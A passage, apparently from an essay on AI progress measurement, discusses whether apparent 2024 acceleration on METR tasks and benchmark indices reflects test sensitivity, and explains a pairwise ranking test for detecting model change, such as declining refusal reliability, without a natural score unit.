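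The dispute affects how we interpret 2024, when both measures show progress speeding up. One explanation, offered in the essay, is that both tests became more sensitive at about that time, which could make steady progress look like acceleration on both scales. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are short single actions, and most of the rest have many steps, so success on them changes more steeply as a model improves. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards likewise separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The agreement between the two measures would then be weaker evidence of acceleration than it would normally be.

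The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive, and the statistical model behind the index is supposed to correct for such differences in sharpness. Comparing leading models with cheaper ones that reach the same scores later could help test this. If the scale is distorted at a particular score, each group should appear to improve faster when it reaches that score, on different dates. If both groups start improving faster on the same date but at different scores, a distortion at one score can't explain it, although a change in the tests at that date could.

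Developers can detect that a model is changing without having a natural unit for its scores. In the example, the ten versions form 45 pairs of an earlier and a later version. The later version would score higher in about 39 of those pairs on average, compared with 22 or 23 if nothing had changed. That difference is about 2.9 times the standard deviation expected by chance, and it would be the same if the developer replaced every score with its logarithm or square. A safety team can therefore establish that refusals are becoming less reliable, or that hacking ability is rising, without determining whether the change is accelerating.
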